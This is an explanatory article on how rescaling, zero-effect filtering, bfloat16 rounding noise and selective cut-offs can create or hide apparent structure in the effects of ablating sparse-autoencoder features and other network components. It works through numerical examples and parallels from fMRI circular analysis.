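# Normalisation and thresholding artefacts in the analysis of small effects inside neural networks

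## What a small effect is and why researchers rescale and filter it

A normalisation or thresholding artefact is a pattern that comes from an analyst's processing of the data. Rescaling the measurements or discarding the smallest ones can produce a cluster, a direction or a simple shape that the system under study does not have. It can also hide real structure. The problem is acute in interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers switch off one part of a network, measure how much the output changes, and very often find that it barely changes. They then filter and rescale these changes before looking for structure in them.

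### From activations to effect vectors

A neural network processes its input through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, which later layers take as input. In a language model, the input is text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the output is a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A fixed formula converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

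Researchers usually measure changes in logits rather than probabilities. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that they do this because a transformer, the design behind most language models, builds its output by adding up contributions from many components. A component can easily add a fixed amount to a logit, but the effect on the probability depends on the logit's previous value, so adding 2 to the logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

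A feature is a direction or unit inside the network that researchers treat as standing for one property of the input or one function. The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a model trained to rewrite a network's activations as a sum of a few features out of a large dictionary. In the standard form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline, an activation vector $x$ passes through two steps:

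$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry $z_k$ is the strength of feature $k$ on this input, each column $d_k$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that the feature adds, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. Training pushes most entries of $z$ to zero. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, preferred a variant that keeps only a fixed number of the largest entries, and used it to train a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4.

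Researchers test whether a feature matters by ablating it, which means removing it, for example by setting $z_k$ to zero, and running the rest of the network. Ablating one SAE feature subtracts $z_k d_k$ from the activations. Activation patching is less destructive because it replaces activations instead of removing them. For example, an analyst runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves some activations, and pastes them into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the model becomes more likely to output "Paris", those activations carry information about the landmark. Zeroing them would also have destroyed any information they carry about the sentence's language or the fact that it concerns a location.

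The effect vector of an ablation in one context is the output after it minus the output before it:

$$\Delta = y_{\text{after}} - y_{\text{before}}$$

A positive entry means that removing the feature raised that token's logit, so the feature had been lowering it. The two runs must differ only in the feature. An SAE never reconstructs activations perfectly, and a careless comparison would count the reconstruction error as part of the effect. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) avoids this by subtracting only the feature's contribution from the original activations.

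The magnitude of the effect is its Euclidean length, and its direction is the vector divided by that length:

$$m = \lVert\Delta\rVert = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \Delta_i^2}, \qquad v = \Delta / m$$

Adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but it counts towards the length of the vector of logit changes. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a uniform shift of 0.1 has length $0.1 \times \sqrt{50{,}000} \approx 22$. Gao and colleagues therefore subtract the median change from every entry before measuring the length, while others centre the logits on their mean.

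To compare two effects, researchers use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(\Delta_a, \Delta_b) = \frac{\Delta_a \cdot \Delta_b}{\lVert\Delta_a\rVert\,\lVert\Delta_b\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two effects equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. It is undefined if either effect has length zero, because the denominator is then zero. Repeating one intervention across many contexts gives a set of effects called an effect cloud. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) analyses these clouds for SAE features in the language model Gemma-2-2B. Most geometric claims about what a feature does are claims about the shape of its effect cloud.

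### Why so many effects are small or zero

The simplest cause of a small effect is that the feature was not active. If $z_k$ is zero, ablation subtracts nothing and the effect is exactly zero. SAEs are designed so that most features are inactive on any given input. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) allow 64 active features per token, which for GPT-2 is about 2% of 3,072. In Li's SAEs, trained on image models, about 2.5% to 9% of features are active.

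The measured effect also depends on which positions in the text the analyst reads, because SAE features fire at only a few of them. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), a probe that reads only the final position often implies a change of zero, or close to it, for ablations whose estimated effect on the model is not negligible. In almost all of these cases, the feature never fired at that position.

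Most active features also have small effects. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied features that respond to a single word, whose effects should be among the easiest to detect. They ablated each feature and recorded the logit of its word. Among features for content nouns, only 13% moved that logit by more than 0.1, and the average change was −0.063. For number features, the figures were 58% and −0.522. At least some of these small changes are more than noise, because in 178 of 208 tests, each on one layer of one model, ablating the features lowered the word's logit significantly more than ablating comparable random features did.

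Cho and colleagues measured only one entry of the effect vector, though, and the norm of the whole vector can be larger. With one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, ablations in the first quarter of the layers changed the word's logit by an average of −0.006, compared with −0.182 in the last quarter. Yet the early ablations disturbed intermediate layers far more than the late ones did. An intervention can therefore have a large effect inside a network but barely change the measured logit.

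Image classifiers behave similarly. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), suppressing a feature only where it was most active in the image had almost no effect on the output. Suppressing it everywhere lowered the logit of the correct class by 0.098 on average and did not change any predicted class.

An ablation can also have a small effect because the rest of the network compensates for it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated single attention layers, which move information between positions in the text. A later attention layer often increased its own contribution and made up for part of what was removed. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found the same thing for individual attention heads, the smaller units within each layer. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of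 the correct token. Without compensation, ablating it should lower the logit by 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3.

Part of this repair needs no clever mechanism at all. Just before the logits, the network divides its activations by a scaling factor $S$ that is proportional to their length. Removing a head usually shortens them, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller and everything that remains gets scaled up. Rushing and Nanda derive the resulting change for a head in the last layer, where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct contribution:

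$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

If the original logit is 15, the head's lost contribution is 0.5 and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, the logit changes by $0.02 \times 15 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.21$. The 2% change in scale therefore hides more than half of the head's contribution.

Researchers disagree about how much of self-repair comes from rescaling. Rushing and Nanda put the share at possibly 30%, and they doubted that the remainder had any single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does. On a true-or-false task in four models, they gradually removed a key signal and measured how the contributions of later components changed. The contributions changed linearly, without the jump expected if the components were switching on in response to the damage. Of 81 components, 68 had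 a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were what Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights, components that had been opposing the signal all along and simply had less to oppose as it was removed. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response in this experiment. The two studies used different tasks and ablated different parts, so both figures may be right. On either account, the size of an ablation effect can understate what the ablated component was doing.

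Other components may also carry the same information. Heimersheim and Nanda compare this to an OR gate, where either A or B is enough to produce the answer, so knocking out only one of them changes nothing. Real backups compensate less completely. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup restored about 70% of the lost contribution, leaving 30% visible. Cho and colleagues found strong redundancy in one family of SAEs. After they ablated a word's feature, the word stayed within twice its original rank in a readout at the same layer 96–98% of the time.

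An effect of length 0.01 may come from a feature that was barely active, or from one that made a real contribution but the rest of the network compensated when it was changed. The length alone isn't enough to tell which.

### Four operations and the reasons for them

Faced with a cloud like this, analysts do some combination of four things. All four have respectable reasons behind them.

Researchers discard effects below a cut-off. This step is the zero-effect filter, and the retained share is the fraction of tested contexts that pass it. Some filtering is unavoidable, since an effect of length zero has no direction to analyse. Rushing and Nanda filtered to study a head's actual job rather than the noise around it. Because a given head matters on only a few tokens, they averaged self-repair over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Li needs to divide by the size of a feature's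 effect, so he keeps the feature only if the effect's squared size is at least $10^{-8}$ of the output's squared size (a length ratio of at least one in ten thousand).

They divide each effect by its own length. A feature is active at different strengths in different contexts, and ablating it at strength 4 removes a vector twice as long as ablating it at strength 2, in exactly the same direction. If the question is whether the feature pushes the output the same way each time, that difference in strength is a nuisance, and division by length removes it. (The later layers are not linear, so the effects at the output need not keep the two-to-one proportion.)

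Researchers rescale a small effect by dividing it by a reference effect, because a change of 0.3 logits is hard to interpret without knowing whether the largest possible change was 0.4 or 40. Li tests whether a feature from one SAE does the same thing as its closest match in a second SAE, trained from a different random start. He sums the squared distance between their two effects over many images, then divides by the summed squared size of the first effect. If the match pushes the output in the same direction but half as far, the result is 0.25, whatever the units. Faithfulness, the share of a model's behaviour that a selected part of the model reproduces, is a ratio of the same kind.

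How large an effect appears depends heavily on the reference it is compared with. When Gao and colleagues replaced activations in GPT-4 with their largest sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, they recovered 98.2% of the performance lost by setting those activations to zero. Yet the patched model was only as good as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

Researchers rescale the effects by the spread of the data because one direction can otherwise dominate all the others. The simplest method is to divide every coordinate by its standard deviation. Whitening instead applies a linear transformation that removes correlations and gives the data equal variance in every direction. Delisle and Tan found that in the middle layers of language models, 70–99.9% of the variance of the activations can lie along a single direction. An SAE for the model Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance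 but still missed a third of the variance outside that direction. These figures describe activations, so whether a given set of effects is equally concentrated has to be checked case by case. If it is, distances and angles computed on the raw vectors mostly describe the dominant direction.

### Three effects, filtered and normalised

A toy case shows what rescaling and filtering can do. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, and an analyst ablates one feature in three contexts. The filter drops any effect vector shorter than 0.000001.

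| Effect vector | Length | Zero-effect filter | Divided by its length |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | kept | (1, 0) |
| (0, 0.01) | 0.01 | kept | (0, 1) |
| (0, 0) | 0 | dropped | no direction |

Before processing, the feature had a strong effect of (3, 0) in one context, a tiny effect of (0, 0.01) in another and no effect in the third. The average effect was (1, 0.0033), which lies within a fifth of a degree of the first axis. Processing shrinks the strong effect to a third of its size and enlarges the tiny one a hundredfold, so two effects that differed by a factor of 300 now have the same length. It also removes the context in which the feature had no effect. The average of the remaining two effects is (0.5, 0.5), at 45 degrees to the first axis, and the removed context is reflected only in the retained share of two thirds.

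Dividing the effects by the length of a reference effect, 3, would have kept their proportions, giving (1, 0), (0, 0.0033) and (0, 0). Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation would instead have made both surviving effects 2.12 long, so they would again have been equal.

A cut-off of 0.1 would also have removed (0, 0.01), leaving a feature that appears to push in only one direction. The analyst can't tell which cut-off is right from the three vectors alone, and also has to know how large an effect this network produces when the intervention should do nothing of interest.

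## Measuring the noise floor before any rescaling

The noise floor is the size of the effect that appears when an intervention should do nothing of interest. Such an effect can be non-zero because the computer rounded the numbers or added them in a different order, or because the two runs differed in more than the feature. An effect no longer than the floor may owe its direction to one of these causes, and dividing it by its length would then give an artefact as much weight as a real effect. Analysts therefore have to measure the floor on the raw effects, before any rescaling.

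### How rounding creates a direction

Language models commonly run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that covers a huge range of values but keeps only about two or three significant digits. Interpretability experiments use it too. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), which intervenes on neurons in medical language models, puts its relative rounding error at about one part in 256. The gap between neighbouring bfloat16 numbers depends on their size:

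$$\text{step}(y) = 2^{\lfloor \log_2 |y| \rfloor} \times 2^{-7}$$

Between 1 and 2 the step is 1/128, or 0.0078. Between 16 and 32 it is 0.125.

In an invented example, eight logits lie between 1 and 2, and ablating a feature raises four of them by 0.002 and lowers the other four by 0.002. The true effect has length 0.0057. Each change is about a quarter of the rounding step of 0.0078, so a stored logit moves only if it was close to a rounding boundary, and on average two of the eight do. When two move, the measured effect has two entries of ±0.0078 and six zeros. Its length is $0.0078 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 0.011$, twice the true length. Once normalised, its two nonzero entries are ±0.71, and it points 60 degrees away from the true direction.

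In the next context, the logits sit at different points between the boundaries, so a different pair moves. A feature with the same effect everywhere therefore seems to act on only two tokens at a time, and on different tokens each time. If the true changes were 0.0005, usually no logit would cross a boundary, and the measured effect would be exactly zero.

*AuroraRL* (2026) compares the weights of a language model before and after one training step. Of the weights that changed in float32, only 1.27% still differed when both versions were in bfloat16. Rounding to bfloat16 made a small change to nearly all the weights look like a change to only a few.

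Rounding error is worse when logits are large. *Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the logits of Pythia-70M, a small language model, share an offset that puts their median at 1,061 without affecting the probabilities. At that size, adjacent bfloat16 values are 8 apart. The top two logits typically differ by only 0.73, so rounding usually erases their order, as well as any ablation effect of a few tenths of a logit.

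Rounding error can also look like a real effect. Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, studied models made by adding together the weight changes from two separate rounds of fine-tuning, and measured how much interaction between the two each layer generates. In bfloat16, the total stayed between 0.0101 and 0.0116 across 1,296 combinations of tasks, prompts, training seeds and mixing strengths, which made it look like a universal constant. Recomputing the same quantity in float32 shrank it to 14–23% of its former size, and the totals then spanned a factor of 3.4. The float32 directions had a median cosine similarity of only 0.15–0.24 with the bfloat16 ones. Most of the apparent constant was rounding error, which hardly varies with the task.

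Zhu's measure was especially sensitive to noise because it adds and subtracts four nearly equal vectors. An effect vector is the difference between two, so it has a milder form of the same problem.

### Why identical runs can agree exactly

Rounding makes the result of a sum depend on its order. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just enough for the total to round up to 1.0078, the next bfloat16 number after 1. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1, and adding 0.0027 to that still gives 1.

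Running the model twice on the same input can fail to reveal the noise, because the two outputs are often identical. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) reports that repeating one bfloat16 matrix multiplication 1,000 times gave the same bits every time. On a graphics processor, the order of addition depends on the shape of the arrays, so it stays the same until the shape changes. This usually happens when the batch size, the number of inputs that the model processes together, changes.

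Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured this noise in the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B. They ran each text through the same model twice, first alone and then in a batch of 32, and recorded how much the gap between the two highest logits changed at 32,640 positions.

| Format | Smallest non-zero change | Standard deviation | Exceeded at 1 position in 1,000 | Positions where the top token changed |
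|---|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 0.000001 | 0.000012 | 0.000055 | 0 |
| float16 | 0.0078 | 0.0105 | 0.047 | 45 |
| bfloat16 | 0.0625 | 0.084 | 0.375 | 320 |

In both 16-bit formats, about half of the changes were exactly zero because the underlying error was smaller than one step. Cho and colleagues found an average change of −0.063 when they ablated features for content nouns. In a single context, an effect of that size would be one step in bfloat16 on this model.

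Measuring at a single combination of text length and batch size can miss the noise completely. In an instruction-tuned version of the model, more than half of the gaps changed at most combinations, but with texts of 512 tokens none changed at any batch size tested. At 384 tokens, the noise was present for batches of 8 and 16 but absent for batches of 32. In another sweep, batches of 16, 32 and 64 produced identical statistics, which suggests that all three used the same order of addition and so amount to only one measurement of the noise.

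Activations are noisy as well. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026), changing only the batch size in bfloat16 moved the activations of three language models by roughly 0.5–1.3% of their length. This happened even with the software's deterministic mode on, because that mode only makes runs of the same shape repeatable. The noise had no consistent direction from one batch size to another, but its variance was larger along the directions in which the activations themselves vary more (a rank correlation of 0.88). In an analysis of principal directions, the noise could therefore look like a faint copy of the real data.

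All the figures in the table are for the gap between two logits, but an effect vector includes noise from the entire vocabulary. If rounding moved half of 50,000 logits by one step of 0.0625, rounding alone would produce an effect vector of length $0.0625 \times \sqrt{25{,}000} \approx 9.9$. The noise floor therefore has to be measured on the same quantity as the effect, with the same centring and the same set of tokens.

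### Keeping reconstruction error out of the baseline

A poor choice of baseline can produce effects far larger than rounding does. Let $x$ be the original activation, $\hat{x}$ the SAE's reconstruction, $z_k d_k$ the contribution of feature $k$, and $f$ the rest of the network. An analyst might compare the ablated reconstruction with the untouched model. The result splits exactly into two parts:

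$$f(\hat{x} - z_k d_k) - f(x) = \underbrace{f(\hat{x} - z_k d_k) - f(\hat{x})}_{\text{removing the feature}} + \underbrace{f(\hat{x}) - f(x)}_{\text{reconstruction error}}$$

The second part does not depend on $k$, so every inactive feature ($z_k = 0$) in that context gets the same non-zero effect.

Suppose the original activation is $x = (10, 5)$, its reconstruction is $\hat{x} = (10, 4)$, and the rest of the network returns its input unchanged. One feature contributes (0.1, 0) to the reconstruction and another contributes (0, 0.05). Their true ablation effects, (−0.1, 0) and (0, −0.05), are at right angles. Measured against the original activation, both effects also include the reconstruction error (0, −1), so they become (−0.1, −1) and (0, −1.05), with a cosine similarity of 0.995. The two unrelated features now look like duplicates, and normalising the effects doesn't change their cosine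 similarity.

Hoang and colleagues avoid this by comparing the ablated reconstruction with the full reconstruction, so that the second part drops out. Li's subtraction from the original activation avoids the error as well:

$$\Delta_{\text{Hoang}} = f(\hat{x} - z_k d_k) - f(\hat{x}), \qquad \Delta_{\text{Li}} = f(x - z_k d_k) - f(x)$$

Both methods are valid, but they can disagree because the later layers are nonlinear and they start from different points. Li's method starts from an activation that the model actually produces. If the two methods give clearly different directions for the same feature, the direction depends partly on the SAE's errors.

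Runs can also diverge when the model generates text. Khatri found that after changing the batch size in bfloat16, the output had diverged by the twentieth generated token in 25% of examples. After that point the model receives different inputs in each run, so it is safer to measure effects on fixed text.

### Repeats, higher precision and controls of equal size

A sensible procedure starts by running the whole pipeline with an intervention that changes nothing. Kousar and Zia (2026) did this with image classifiers in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*. The predictions were identical, and the output probabilities differed by a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) of 0.0000008. A larger divergence would have suggested a bug or a mismatched baseline. The analyst then repeats the same pair of runs at several batch sizes,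 checks that the outputs differ in their last digits, and records the spread of the effect in each context.

The next step is to repeat the measurement in float32 on at least a sample of contexts. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, this cut the noise by a factor of about 7,000. The calculation itself has to run in float32, because converting finished bfloat16 results to float32 does not recover the lost precision. Float16 is less noisy than bfloat16 but covers a smaller range, and Khatri had to discard it for Gemma-3-4B because the activations overflowed.

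The subtraction also needs 64-bit precision. *The Mask Is Not the Model* (2026) describes a defect in an early version of its own measuring code, which converted 64-bit values to float32 before subtracting them. The defect was detectable because the differences were powers of two. A histogram of the raw effect entries is an easy way to check for this.

Zhu also calculated a floor directly by shifting the stored activations by half a step and carrying the shifts through the subtraction in 64-bit arithmetic. Zhu then marked any layer below that floor as uninterpretable.

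An effect that passes all these tests may still be weak evidence about the feature, because any change of the same size might have produced it. Kousar and Zia replaced the output of one block of layers with its average value and measured the loss of accuracy. They then applied the same change with its channels shuffled, which preserves its size but destroys its relation to what the block had computed. In the model MambaVision-T, the real ablations reduced accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average. The shuffled ones reduced it by almost exactly as much, with a 90% interval for the difference of −0.044 to +0.016 points. In another model, DeiT-Small, some real ablations reduced accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than their shuffled versions, so the test can detect when the content of a change matters.

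One shuffle is not enough, because ten shuffles of the same block in MambaVision-T produced losses with a standard deviation of 0.03–0.08 points, which is sizeable next to 0.34.

For a single SAE feature, the equivalent control is a random vector of length $\lVert z_k d_k \rVert$, or another active feature scaled to that length. Equal length does not guarantee an equal expected effect, though. In *Features that Make a Difference* (2024), the length of a random perturbation only weakly predicted how much it changed the model's loss. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) uses a better baseline, random directions with the same covariance as real activations, which favours the directions in which activations usually vary. In that paper, the model's output barely changed for small perturbations, then changed more steeply as they grew. The effect of a control that is twice as long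 therefore can't be halved to make it comparable.

### An effect of 0.001 that is probably real

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) used paired controls to test very small effects. They used the weights of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict which SAE features act as "key hubs", which attract attention from later positions. They ablated up to 100 of these features per layer and measured the change in average attention from later positions to the position where the feature fired. They paired each hub with a control feature that they did not expect to steer attention. The control fired at the same position in the same prompt, and its decoder vector $d_k$ had a length within 5% of the hub's.

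Ablating a hub typically changed incoming attention by about 0.001. Liu and Deng's layer-by-layer medians for the controls run from 0.0000086 to 0.00023, with a middle value near 0.00008, so the gap is closer to tenfold than to the hundredfold implied by their figure of about 0.00001 for most controls. The median ratio within hub-control pairs was 9 to 37, depending on the layer and model, and the hub had the larger effect in 88–98% of pairs. That percentage would be near 50% if the hubs were no different from their controls.

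The absolute number is small mainly because the measure averages over the later positions, typically 50 to 80 of them. A hub that drew an extra 0.06 of one position's attention, and no extra from 59 others, would score exactly 0.001, though the effect on that one position is not negligible.

However, Liu and Deng matched the controls to the hubs only on the length of $d_k$, while ablation removes $z_k d_k$. They tested each hub on the prompt that activates it most strongly, but the control only had to be active on that prompt. The hub's $z_k$ may well have been larger, so part of the ratio may come from removing a longer vector. Scaling the control's $z_k d_k$ to the same length as the hub's would show whether it does.

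A companion experiment in the same paper shows why the controls also need a noise floor. Ablating features tied to particular words changed those words' logits by medians of 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for controls. In Gemma-2-9B, every control median is a whole multiple of 1/128, from 2/128 to 6/128, a pattern that bfloat16 logits would produce. The word features clearly have an effect, but a ratio that divides by such a control may be dividing by rounding error.

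Averaging can also reveal an effect smaller than one rounding step. With noise of 0.084 per context, the average over 10,000 contexts has a standard error of $0.084/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.00084$ from noise alone. An average effect of 0.005 would stand out clearly, provided that the errors are independent and centred on zero. Averaging lengths does not work, because noise can only add to the expected squared length:

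$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 = \lVert\Delta_{\text{true}}\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert\varepsilon\rVert^2$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the measurement noise. A thousand contexts of pure noise have an average length well above zero.

### Noise within a context and variation between contexts

A feature's effect can also vary with context. Suppose ablating one feature raises a logit by 0.3 in half of the contexts and lowers it by 0.3 in the other half, while ablating a second feature has no effect but is measured with noise of standard deviation 0.3. Both sets of measurements average to zero with the same spread, so averaging can't distinguish them, even though the first feature has a strong effect in every context.

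Repeated runs separate them. Write the effect on one logit in context $c$ and run $r$ as

$$\Delta_{c,r} = \mu + u_c + \varepsilon_{c,r}$$

where $\mu$ is the average effect, $u_c$ is the real departure from it in that context, and $\varepsilon_{c,r}$ is noise. Let $s_w^2$ be the variance between runs within a context, averaged over contexts, and $s_b^2$ the variance of the context averages. With $R$ independent runs per context, the estimated variance of the real differences is

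$$\hat{\sigma}_u^2 = s_b^2 - \frac{s_w^2}{R}$$

With four runs, $s_w = 0.08$ and $s_b = 0.10$, the estimated real standard deviation is about 0.092, so nearly all the variation comes from the model. With $s_b = 0.04$, the estimate is zero, and the apparent differences between contexts are what noise alone would produce. If the runs all use the same batch shape, $s_w$ is zero and the formula counts all the rounding error as variation from the model.

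Yuan and colleagues warn of the same confusion in benchmark scores. For one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in bfloat16, accuracy on a mathematics test had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across 12 combinations of hardware and batch size, with no random sampling. In float32 the standard deviation was zero. An error bar that ignores this mixes the model's uncertainty with variation from rounding. The mixture is harder to spot in an effect cloud, because a feature that helps the model copy words should push towards a different word in each context, and noise also produces scattered directions.

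## Choosing a cut-off and reading what survives it

Once analysts know the noise floor, they have to decide which effects to keep. Every later statistic covers only those effects, so the choice of cut-off can make a feature look stronger or more consistent than it is.

### Four kinds of cut-off

A numerical-zero cut-off, such as Li's limit of one ten-thousandth of the output's length, removes only effects that are zero or very close to it. Any analysis that computes cosines needs such a cut-off, but it does not distinguish effects that matter from those that don't. It also lets rounding error through, because rounding in bfloat16 can produce an effect dozens of times longer than the cut-off.

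A noise-based cut-off keeps an effect only if it exceeds what a control intervention produces, for example the 99th percentile of the control effects. The advantage is that the error rate is known. About 1% of contexts without a real effect will pass, which is still about 100 false positives in 10,000 such contexts. The cut-off also depends on the precision of the measurement. Switching to float32 lowers it so far that real effects can pass even if they are far too small to matter.

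A fixed magnitude cut-off, such as the 0.1 logits that Cho and colleagues used to count effective features, makes sense when the analyst can explain why a smaller effect would be unimportant. It treats every feature alike, so the shares retained for different features can be compared. But a cut-off is only meaningful for the quantity it was chosen for. A change of 0.1 is substantial for a single logit but indistinguishable from rounding error in the length of a vector with 50,000 entries.

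A top-k rule keeps the $k$ largest effects. It fixes how much there is to examine and allows a fair comparison of two methods at the same size. However, it returns $k$ items even from pure noise.

Different cut-off rules can keep very different sets of effects. For example, ten effects might have lengths 0, 0, 0, 0.002, 0.01, 0.03, 0.06, 0.15, 0.4 and 2, with a noise floor of 0.05. A numerical-zero cut-off keeps seven, the noise-based cut-off keeps four and a fixed cut-off of 0.1 keeps three. A top-5 rule keeps five, including one below the noise floor.

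### Fourteen contexts out of 64

Suppose an analyst ablates a feature in 64 contexts and the output changes in only 14. The effects in those 14 have a mean cosine similarity of 0.95. This average excludes the 50 contexts where the output did not change, so it does not show that the feature has a highly consistent effect across all 64.

The mean only covers pairs in which both effects have a direction. The share of such pairs is

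$$\frac{14 \times 13}{64 \times 63} = \frac{182}{4{,}032} \approx 0.045$$

The mean cosine of 0.95 describes only 91 of the 2,016 pairs, or 4.5%. The share of usable pairs is roughly the square of the share of contexts retained, so keeping 22% of the contexts leaves few pairs. Counting the undefined cosines as zero would lower the mean to 0.043, but that is no better, because it treats a missing effect as one at right angles to all the others.

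It is better to report both how often the feature changed the output and how consistent the direction was. The feature changed the output in 14 of 64 contexts, and in those 14 the direction was nearly the same each time. This agreement describes only those 14 contexts, not the feature in general.

The analyst should also give the retained share among contexts where the feature was active, because the overall share would be 22% in either of the following cases. If the feature was active in only 16 of the 64 contexts, ablating it had an effect in 14 of those 16, and most of the 50 zeros come from contexts where there was nothing to remove. If it was active in all 64, ablating it usually made no difference.

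### Why survivors look stronger than they are

Cut-offs above zero cause a further problem, because they favour effects that happened to come out large. In an invented example, many estimates of one feature's effect on a logit follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The analyst keeps only those above 0.2. That is one standard deviation above the mean, so about 16% survive. Their average is

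$$0.1 + 0.1 \times \frac{\varphi(1)}{1 - \Phi(1)} = 0.1 + 0.1 \times \frac{0.242}{0.159} \approx 0.25$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard normal curve and $\Phi$ the area to its left. The filter has made the average effect look two and a half times as large as it is.

The average of the survivors says surprisingly little about the true effect. Here is the same cut-off of 0.2 applied to three features with different true means and the same spread:

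| True mean effect | Retained share | Average of survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 16% | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 50% | 0.28 |

The effects that survive the cut-off are almost as large for a feature with no average effect as for one with a mean effect of 0.2. Most of the information that distinguishes the two features is in the share of effects retained, which papers can easily leave out.

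Whether 0.25 is wrong depends on where the spread comes from. If all of it is measurement noise, the true effect is 0.1 in every context, and measuring the survivors again would give an average of 0.1. If all of it is real variation between contexts, a second measurement would again give 0.25, because the survivors do have stronger effects, although they are unrepresentative. If a share $\rho$ of the variance is real, the second measurement would average about $0.1 + 0.15\rho$, which is about 0.18 when half the variance is real.

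### Circular analysis

Neuroscientists call this problem circular analysis, or double dipping. It occurs when researchers use the same data to select cases and to test a claim about them, and the selection affects the test even if there is no real effect. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) demonstrated it with brain scans. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records activity in many thousands of small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels, and researchers usually analyse only the voxels that respond to their experiment.

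Kriegeskorte and colleagues used scans of people looking at pictures of objects while doing one of two judgement tasks. Using all the scanning runs, they selected voxels that responded differently to any two conditions. They then trained a decoder on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. The decoder identified both the kind of object and the task with more than 90% accuracy. When they replaced the scans with random numbers, they got equivalent results. Splitting the runs did not prevent this because they had already used the test runs to select the voxels.

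With independent selection, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, the decoder still identified the kind of object about 75% of the time but could no longer identify the task, although the circular analysis had made both results look equally convincing.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues found at least one analysis of this kind in 42% of the 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. The distortion may often be small or affect a side result, so they did not conclude that the papers' main claims were all wrong.

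*Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (Vul, Harris and colleagues, 2009) shows how a cut-off can inflate the effects that survive it. Vul and colleagues obtained details of 53 studies. In 28 of them, researchers had selected voxels whose activity correlated strongly with a personality or behavioural measure, then reported the correlation in those same voxels. Vul and colleagues simulated this with noise for 10 people and 10,000 voxels, keeping voxels with a positive correlation significant at the 1% level. With so few people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 to pass, so the survivors' average will be above 0.7 whether or not the voxels have anything to do with personality. Critics replied that the inflation in the published studies was modest, around 0.12. Its size depends on the noise, the number of voxels and the cut-off, so researchers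 have to work it out for each study.

Selection can also create a false difference between groups. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the example of neurons that show no overall response to a treatment. When researchers split the neurons by their activity before treatment, the quiet ones seem to become more active. Some were quiet only by chance and would have moved back towards the average without the treatment. An analyst who sorts contexts into "strong" and "weak" by their measured effects runs the same risk.

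Effect vectors offer a less obvious route to circularity, because filtering on length can inflate agreement in direction. If the true effect is $\mu$ and the noise is $\varepsilon$, the squared length of the measured effect is

$$\lVert \mu + \varepsilon \rVert^2 = \lVert\mu\rVert^2 + 2\,\mu\cdot\varepsilon + \lVert\varepsilon\rVert^2$$

The middle term is positive when the noise points the same way as the true effect. Such measurements are longer and more likely to pass the cut-off, so those that do agree with one another more than the full set would.

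The standard remedy is separate data, which can mean separate contexts or separate measurements of the same contexts. Choosing a cut-off on half of the contexts and applying it to the other half prevents the analyst from tuning it to get a good result. It does not remove the inflation in the example above, because a cut-off of 0.2 applied to new contexts will again leave survivors averaging 0.25. To remove the inflation, the analyst needs two measurements of each context with independent noise, using the first to decide whether to keep the context and the second to estimate the effect.

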